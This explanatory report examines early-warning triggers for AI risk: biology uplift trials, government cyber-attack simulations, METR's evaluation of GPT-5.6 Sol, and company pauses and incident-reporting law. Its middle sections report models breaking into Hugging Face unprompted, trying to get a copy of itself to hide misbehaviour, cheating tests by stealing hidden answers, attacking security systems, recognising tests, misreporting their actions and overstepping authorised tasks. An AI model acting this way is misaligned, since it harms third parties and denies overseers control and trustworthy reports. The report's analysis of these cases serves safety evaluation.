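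The trial also demanded less of participants than making a weapon would. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project. To relate the results to real danger, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among those who answered both surveys, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after they learned the results. In the first survey, forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without. Their median then rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, so they expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to roughly double the danger. These are judgements about rare events, and the forecasters had just misjudged the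 trial itself, but they suggest that real risk rises proportionally much less than success in the laboratory.

### Was it the hands or the advice?

Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why the written test results differed from the laboratory results. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The participants may also not have made full use of the models, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, more use of the models did not bring more success at growing cells.

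Zhang and colleagues saw the same weakness in written work, where the models alone often beat the novices using them. By May 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help, about twice the assisted novices' score.

If the main obstacle was lack of manual skill, written tests may keep raising false alarms however much models improve. If it was bad advice, the alarm was early, because advice gets better with each generation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found a good deal of bad advice. In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17, which requires reading sequences but no manual skill. The original analysis counted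 56 members of the AI group as having requested the right fragments, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones. On their final attempt, only 29 had both a workable combination and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

The success rate in the lab was therefore as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), compared with the 21 percent (12 of 56) implied by the original count. Nobody can know how the others would have done with better advice, so 41 percent may be too high. But Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly written questions better. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written by laboratory scientists, goes further and argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills, which would make inexperience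 a poor safeguard. Both analyses come from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that has some stake in the value of written tests because it developed the Virology Capabilities Test. Still, the notebook evidence is specific, and it weakens the case for treating the 2025 result as reassurance about later models.

Repeating the trial with current models would be the natural way to settle this. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as future work. The forecasters expected 7 percent of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat.

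Trials are too slow to work well as triggers. The trial run by the nonprofit Active Site cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during that time. The METR post therefore proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether developers are still interpreting the cheaper tests correctly. Companies would build their safeguards before a trial showed an urgent need for them. This works for a model that stays on the company's servers, where the company can tighten safeguards after release, but not for one whose weights are public.

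Developers are also trying to make the cheap tests more realistic. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from figures in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of lab work. Such a test may better predict how good a model's advice would be in a real lab, but it still doesn't include novices trying to use that advice.

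### A simulated attack before the real ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed to complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in 3 of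 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent for 3 successes in 10, and from about 26 to 88 percent for 6 in 10. Chance could account for much of the apparent improvement in one month, but not for the main finding that a model could now complete the whole attack, which none had done before.

AISI also tracks growth with a separate set of shorter hacking tasks. It estimates the length of task, measured in hours of expert work, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the faster trend. The earlier example of alert thresholds used these two rates. In that example, safeguards were almost four months late when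 developers planned for the slower rate but the faster one held. The newest models might have made the delay longer, but AISI did not know whether they marked a lasting acceleration.

Whether these test results gave usable warning of the real breaches of summer 2026, such as the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, depends on the kind of warning needed. AISI's first result came about three months earlier. It led AISI to urge organisations to install security updates, restrict access and keep proper logs, and three months is long enough to do at least some of that.

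The simulation was easier than a real target because it had no active defenders, gave the attacker network access from the start, and did not penalize actions that would have set off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system. A company that treated the score as proof of that ability would have risked a false alarm.

The larger gap concerned what a model would do unprompted. Testing what a model can do when instructed gives little evidence of this. AISI had directed Mythos Preview to attack and given it the access to do so, whereas nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

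Some evidence about this second matter appeared on 26 June, about two weeks before the break-in, when METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had told METR of internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and of a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get round restrictions. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this behaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse. METR had concentrated on capability, which it considered the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. OpenAI's main thresholds also concern capability, so a tendency to get round restrictions did not by itself cross any of them. In hindsight, that tendency was a closer sign of the break-in than the hacking scores were, though it indicated only a type of behaviour,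 not a target or date.

### One model, three scores

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how much a leading indicator can depend on a scoring rule. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard setup, either exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbade. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

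| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

Under the usual rule, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If a company had set an alert at 20 hours, the model would not have triggered it under that rule but would clearly have triggered it under either of the other two.

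Whether a stolen answer should count as a success depends on the danger being tested. For automated research, a stolen answer is useless, so counting it as a success would raise a false alarm. For hacking, breaking into the test environment to steal the answer is close to the skill the threshold covers, so counting it as a failure could delay the alarm. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of others partly on the long-term trend and partly on other scores that OpenAI supplied, so it was partly trusting the company whose model it was evaluating. OpenAI also had the right to review the report. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

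Long tasks are a weak point of these tests even when models follow the rules. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. When a model reaches a test's ceiling, testers can't tell how far beyond it the model is. If the danger level lies above the ceiling, the alarm may come late. On an easy screening test, reaching the ceiling leads to false alarms instead.

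Weak elicitation, the failure to bring out a model's best performance, tends mainly to delay alarms. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on each of its shorter tasks, but allows up to 100 million in the simulated attack, where performance was still rising at the limit. Without the lower cap, models succeed on the shorter tasks too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The cap understates what current models can do, but AISI accepts this because applying the same cap to all models makes current ones comparable with older ones. The capped figure is therefore suitable for drawing a trend, but a company that compared it directly with a danger level would underestimate how close its model was to that level.

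It has become more common for models to recognise when they are being tested, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues. A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test gets the same result as a model that is safe everywhere, so a good score provides little evidence either way. METR, which saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Ruling this out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an outside evaluator does not get in an ordinary pre-release test.

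### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Even a perfectly honest test can miss a danger because it is too small. Suppose testers send a model n requests and see no dangerous answers. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 test requests, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, a billion similar requests from the public would produce three million dangerous answers. Testing a billion requests in advance is impractical, so researchers look for ways to extrapolate from smaller tests.

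*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each test request will produce an unwanted behaviour, even if it has not yet done so. It finds that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows. In a simplified example, the riskiest of 100 requests might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the riskiest of 1,000 a one-in-100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 a one-in-10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of ten million requests would produce a dangerous answer one time in ten. Testers could therefore predict that users would soon see failures, even if testing had produced none.

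Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts can predict when various behaviours will emerge, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power, for up to a thousand times as many requests as were tested. A test with 10,000 requests could therefore support a forecast for ten million, which is a large gain but still a hundred times fewer than a billion. The method also assumes that test requests resemble what users will send. That assumption fails if attackers invent a new approach after release or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and the forecast would then be too low and the alarm late.

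Developers designing a safeguard need to know what a behaviour will look like, which a forecast of its frequency does not show. *PosteriorBench* (November 2026) tests methods for finding realistic examples. A method has to produce the failures that would occur in a model's ordinary transcripts, in roughly the same proportions. The benchmark measures how realistic and varied the examples are, how often a method produces the behaviour, and how much computation the method uses.

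None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which generates ordinary transcripts, keeps those that show the behaviour, and trains a copy of the model on them. The baseline is less useful for the rarest dangers because it needs real examples. If a behaviour occurs once in a million transcripts, collecting 100 examples requires generating about 100 million transcripts.

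## What have companies done on early warning alone?

Since 2025, developers have acted several times on similarly uncertain test results, before anyone had confirmed the kind of harm they feared. At first they released the models with added safeguards against biological weapons. In 2026, when they were also worried about hacking and about models that overstep their instructions, they also began to hold models back.

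### Safeguards against an unproven danger

Before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, Anthropic judged that the model was far enough below its weapons threshold to need only ordinary protections. But the model had improved on some proxy tasks for biological weapons, and Anthropic expected its successors to come near the threshold or cross it. It therefore decided to protect its next most advanced model at its third safety level, ASL-3, even if tests had not yet shown that this was needed. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted the protections ready before its policy required them, and wanted to start learning from their use.

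The next model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tasks, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside red teams found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not come near the threshold. These results did not establish that Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic said it was still investigating and might remove the new protections if the model turned out not to need them.

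The main protection was a set of classifiers, separate language models that screen requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are very large files, this limit would make them slow to copy and a thief more likely to be caught.

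In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology, OpenAI described how it would strengthen its safeguards and expand its testing. In July it applied the "High" designation to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks for users. Google DeepMind has announced that models reached an alert threshold, which is a weaker finding than reaching a capability threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a new model would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

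The laboratory trial from the summer of 2025 is the best later evidence on whether these precautions were necessary. Its null result is some evidence of a false alarm, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires the company to maintain or improve its existing protections against weapons misuse, so a precaution first taken for one model is now a standing requirement.

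### How "we cannot rule it out" reverses the burden of proof

Under the policy that applied to Opus 4, a model needed stronger protections if it had reached a threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one. Anthropic therefore had to apply the stronger protections even when it was only unsure whether a model had reached a threshold.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a model that had passed an easy biology test had an 18 percent chance of being dangerous, and a model that had failed it had a 0.4 percent chance. Suppose one company demands proof of danger and adds safeguards only if it is at least 90 percent sure that a model is dangerous, while another demands proof of safety and adds them unless it is at least 95 percent sure that the model is safe. Neither company would add safeguards to the model that failed, and only the second would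 add them to the model that passed.

The two companies disagree only about models that can't be clearly placed above or below a threshold. Such models are likely to become more common as capabilities grow because, as Anthropic noted, it takes longer to determine a model's status when it is close to a threshold.

A developer that has to act only when danger is proven has little reason to improve its tests, since an ambiguous result lets it carry on. If it must prove safety instead, an ambiguous result costs it money, and a better test might save some of that money. The drawback of requiring proof of safety is a large number of false alarms. If a developer adds safeguards to every model with an 18 percent chance of being dangerous, about four in five of those models will not have needed them. These false alarms would be expected under the rule and would not show that the developer had judged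 badly.

Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. Anthropic's plan allowed for this, because the company could refine the classifiers or switch them off. The strictness of a reversed burden of proof also depends on who decides when a danger has been ruled out, and in each of these cases the developer decided.

OpenAI has since extended the idea beyond capability thresholds. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and another before its public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Staff who want to proceed must therefore supply evidence of safety even if no test has indicated a danger.

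### Why a precaution that works looks like a false alarm

Suppose a developer adds safeguards to a model and a year passes without an attack. The safeguards may have stopped one, or the model may have been harmless all along. We would expect a year without an attack in either case, so it does little to show which explanation is right.

To see how little, take the model with an 18 percent chance of being dangerous. Assume that a dangerous model without safeguards would lead to an attack in 1 percent of years, and that safeguards would prevent nine out of ten of those attacks. After a quiet year with safeguards, Bayes' rule gives:

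chance of danger = (0.18 × 0.999) / (0.18 × 0.999 + 0.82 × 1) ≈ 17.99 percent

A quiet year would be hardly more informative without the safeguards. The chance that the model is dangerous would be about 17.85 percent after such a year, because even a dangerous model would rarely lead to an attack. A quiet year is therefore almost no evidence for a critic who says the safeguards were unnecessary, or for a company that takes credit for the quiet.

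Other evidence can separate the two explanations. Researchers can test the model with its safeguards removed, as in the laboratory trial. The developer can also examine what its safeguards blocked, although a blocked request shows only that somebody asked, not that the answer would have worked. After a real incident, the developer can recreate it with the safeguards on. OpenAI did this after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI was judging its own work, but an outside evaluator with enough access could repeat the test.

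### From doubt to designation in 25 days

Developers can resolve doubts about a model's hacking abilities much faster than doubts about its abilities in biology. OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, and strengthened its safeguards with each later release. Less than seven months later, it had a model at "Critical", the next level up, so the February precaution was a well-timed response to rising capability. But "High" requires safeguards only before deployment, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test.

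OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "Critical" ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and the results of the previous few days' tests. A model meets the "Critical" definition if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the definition if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

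The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and set up monitors to interrupt risky actions during training and testing. On 18 August the paused work had yet to move to the stricter controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

In the meantime, OpenAI collected better evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

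Experts then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system with strong defences. It built a browser attack that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI designated the model "Critical".

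The doubt was easier to settle because a working attack on a real browser is itself an example of the dangerous ability. Researchers can demonstrate one on their own machines without hurting anyone, while a biologist cannot safely demonstrate a biological weapon. But the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI published only a few examples, so outsiders have to trust the company that the ability extends to many.

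The designation confirmed that the alarm about Astra's abilities was correct. Whether the model was safe to release also depended on its safeguards and behaviour. In tests with prompts designed to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. There were further layers of protection for requests the model didn't refuse.

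OpenAI also gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, along with the opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is more reassuring if OpenAI ran many tests.

Astra is only partly a case of action on early warning, because some of its delay was a response to the Hugging Face break-in. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and held back larger training runs for future versions until 28 August. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks in all, but the share due to the break-in is unknown.

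### A model held back for its behaviour

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it on 28 September over safety concerns about its tendencies. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

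Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing complex tasks that earlier models might have left incomplete. The two changes may be related, because a model that has learned to push through obstacles may treat a missing permission as one. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it overcome obstacles.

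GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of a release standard for alignment, not one of OpenAI's capability thresholds. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar", but the press accounts give no score or pass mark. So outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell, or whether OpenAI would make the same decision about another model with the same results.

OpenAI was still withholding the model on 18 November. Without public use, nobody may ever know what harm its release would have done. But this warning had more real-world evidence behind it than the biological ones, because OpenAI's agents had already gone beyond their authorised tasks and broken into another company.

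### A delay without a stated trigger

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model. It would start in January instead of November, at least six weeks late. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, and that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was now moving more than 100 others. It was also building highly restricted computing clusters, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

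Some earlier restrictions became public at the same time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and had limited internal use of one model until it could do more testing.

The company also introduced a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time it will not use the model for research into making future models more capable, though it can begin work on safety, security and alignment once it has cleared the model for internal use. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei presented the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. He wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90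 days.

Anthropic had early evidence to act on. Less than three weeks before the essay, it disclosed that it met its threshold for automated research. METR had also estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Amodei explained the delay as a decision to hold the company to a "higher standard of safety".

This makes the delay hard to evaluate as an if-then commitment. Anthropic will extend it if Amodei is not satisfied with progress by January, but outsiders do not know what would satisfy him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had made a similar complaint about the summer's slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

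### What the precautions cost

The companies have said a good deal about the kinds of cost they accepted, but have given few numbers.

| Case | Computing and staff | Legitimate work blocked | Delay | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | "Moderate" extra computing; more than 100 security controls | Some requests; no rate given | Released with the safeguards in place | Some vetted users exempt from certain blocks |
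| Astra | New monitoring, isolation and testing; no figure given | Some tasks, including work unrelated to security; no rate given | Several weeks for parts of development and release | Advanced cyber work limited at first to a small group of testers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Further research into the cause | None, as the model was not released | October launch cancelled; still held back on 18 November | No public access |
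| Anthropic's next model | More than 100 staff moved, after dozens earlier | None yet | At least six weeks | 14-day wait before use in capabilities research |

The most important missing figure is the rate at which classifiers block harmless requests. Even a low rate can affect many people when attackers are rare. If one request in a million is dangerous and a classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand, it would block about 1,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one it receives.

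An average also doesn't show whether some users are wrongly blocked more often than others. If biologists made 1 percent of all requests and every wrongly blocked request was theirs, the same classifier would block 10 percent of their requests. Anthropic reduces this problem by exempting some users from the classifiers' restrictions. To qualify, an organisation must have an established relationship with the company and pass a check of its legitimacy, security and record of compliance, which may be difficult for a new laboratory.

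Astra's restrictions could hinder the people they were meant to protect. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and said they might slow or stop defensive security work. Defenders looking for flaws to repair may send requests very similar to those of attackers looking for flaws to exploit. If the monitor halts a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's API stops.

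### Do companies act early only when it is cheap?

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a commentator's 2026 blog post, states this objection in its title. It argues that Anthropic had given up its last binding commitment by April, then raised money and filed to go public. The 2025 cases fit the objection fairly well, since Anthropic and OpenAI could add safeguards and still sell the models, and Anthropic expected its classifiers to affect only a narrow range of requests.

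Preparation is supposed to make a precaution less disruptive. Anthropic decided on stronger protections before it knew whether Opus 4 would need them, so it had them ready at launch. If it had waited for proof, it might have had to choose between delaying the model and releasing it without them. Little disruption when a precaution is triggered could therefore reflect either good planning or a lack of resolve.

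In 2026, the companies gave up launches and time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a "real competitive cost" from its September pause, which followed an incident. These statements give no figures, and both companies have an interest in appearing willing to make sacrifices.

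A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay caused a real but limited loss. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, a developer six weeks behind would have models that handle tasks about 19 percent shorter (1 − 1/2^(1.4/4.7) ≈ 0.19). Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up about half of it. The actual loss should be smaller, since the company continued its smaller research projects and expected them to make up some of the time, though "far from all" of it.

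A company probably loses much less progress from the 14-day wait. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster than the previous one, a company that goes two weeks without it would lose 2.8 days of progress (14 × 0.2). With the 90-day wait that Amodei would like legislators to consider, the loss would be 18 days.

Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after going public, when it could have expected investors to react badly. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because other news may have moved it, and investors may have cared more about what the essay implied about the strength of future models.

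The timing of these decisions makes it harder to argue that test results alone were enough. In these cases, all the delays came after the Hugging Face break-in, including Anthropic's, although no incident of Anthropic's own had prompted that delay. The delays may show that test results carry more weight once an incident has made the danger believable, though by then the models were also more capable and the public more worried.

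Companies also tend to announce the warnings they act on, so the ones they discount are harder to find. Anthropic may have discounted one in August 2026, when it judged that it had not yet met its threshold for automated research. Under the standard the company used for Opus 4, a speed-up of 1.97 against a threshold of two would hardly have counted as "sufficiently far below".

Amodei's decision in January will be a better test of the objection than the first six weeks of the delay, because Anthropic would have to extend the delay with less of its lead left and without knowing whether its competitors had also slowed down.

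## What do triggers based on incidents catch, and what do they miss?

Test results had indicated rising danger for months before the Hugging Face break-in, but the long delays came only after it. One possible lesson is that incidents should have been the trigger all along. A developer following that rule would wait to adopt burdensome safeguards until investigators had confirmed an incident.

### The case for waiting

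Incidents are harder to dispute than test scores because the harm is visible without a benchmark. A company that dislikes a test result can question the test's design, prompts or pass mark, but it can't easily explain away missing money or deleted files. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists harms to which general-purpose AI has already contributed, including a $25.6 million scam and the accidental deletion of all of a company's code.

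Triggers based on incidents also don't require a theory that connects a test to a harm. Using a biology score as a trigger requires assumptions about who would attack, what skills they lack, and how well the test questions measure those skills. The 2025 laboratory trial showed how easily the last of these assumptions can fail. Once an attack has happened, none of them are needed, because the attacker has already completed every step.

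Reports of incidents are also less likely to be hype. A developer that announces a dangerous ability is also advertising a powerful product, so sceptics have some reason to discount the warning. The victim of a break-in has no such motive, and it has its own evidence. Hugging Face, for example, detected the July intrusion in its own systems, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

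Restrictions on a popular product need public support, which a real event can generate but a test score rarely does. After the break-in, state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called it a "warning shot" and urged the leading companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing their work, with outside verification.

Finally, incidents can reveal dangers that no tester thought of. Wei and Heim point out that models may show unexpected abilities after release, and that people use the same model in many fields, so audits before release cannot catch everything.

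These arguments are strongest for harms that are frequent, small and reversible, and weakest where the first event could be a catastrophe.

### What waiting can cost

Some harms, such as the release of a pathogen, are irreversible, so a trigger that requires confirmed harm can protect people only from later attacks.

It can also be unclear whether a model caused an incident. When a person acts on a model's advice, investigators have to work out what that person would have managed without it. Causation can be easier to trace when an agent breaks into a network by itself, because it may leave logs of every step.

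A developer often can't see what happens outside its own systems. It may notice that a user has obtained advice on a weapon, or that someone has copied a model's weights, but not what the user or thief does next. Police or doctors may later see the harm without knowing about the conversation or the theft. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls this "detection asymmetry" and adds that developers have the least institutional incentive to report what they see.

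Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state-run influence campaigns produced no signal in any developer's systems. National intelligence work and investigative journalism uncovered these campaigns.

### What counts as an incident in law

The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) both define the incidents that companies must report. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four outcomes (European Commission, *Article 3*). SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

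| Law | Category | What must have happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health | The harm itself |
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The disruption itself |
| EU AI Act | Infringement of Union-law obligations meant to protect fundamental rights | A breach of the law, even without physical harm |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to property or the environment | The harm itself |
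| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| SB 53 | A catastrophic risk that materialises | Resulting harm |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| SB 53 | A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No harm, but a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the deception |

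Only the last of the Californian categories can apply before anyone is harmed. Under the first category, the theft of a frontier model's weights would become a critical safety incident only once it led to death or injury, which the developer might never hear about. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California concluded the Hugging Face breach fell short of the law's reporting threshold.

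A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so it does not require developers to report other imminent dangers. From 2027 the Office will publish an anonymised annual summary.

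In the EU, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*), while providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the AI Office under a separate article (European Commission, 2025). The Commission's draft guidance also applies Article 73 to "widespread infringements", which include some breaches of the law that are likely to cause harm but have not yet done so. Providers may therefore have to report before any harm occurs, but only after a breach.

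A voluntary EU code of practice adds deadlines for reporting incidents involving general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign it must report an incident within two to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also monitor press reports, research papers and incident databases, which should reveal some of the harm that their own systems cannot.

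These reporting duties do not require a pause. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but lets the developers decide what that response is. An incident can therefore meet the legal definition without triggering any commitment to delay a model.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues examined how well incident triggers work by designing one and trying it on real cases. Their trigger would start an international response, not a pause at one company, but it raises the same problem of which events should count. They reviewed AI laws and the rules of other industries, and reduced 27 candidate considerations to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

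1. Did AI play a causal part?
2. Is the incident within scope, or does an exclusion such as military use apply?
3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a dangerous model's weights, or loss of the developer's control?
4. Does it belong to a pattern of related incidents that the assessor should consider together?
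5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale of severity?
6. Could it spread across borders in a way that calls for international coordination?
7. Could it leave irreversible harm beyond the country where it began?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed poor controls elsewhere?

An incident can lead to escalation that mobilises an international response, an alert that offers information or support, or no action. Criterion 3 is the main exception to waiting for harm, and it has a precedent in the World Health Organization's list of diseases that countries must always report.

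The table shows the result for each of the ten incidents.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity level 4 |
| Users of xAI's Grok create sexualised images of real people without consent, at up to about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Pattern of incidents that crosses borders |
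| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users across several providers suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Pattern with cross-border, irreversible harm |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert | Warning of worse harm at larger scale |
| Indian authorities disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
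| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military exclusion |
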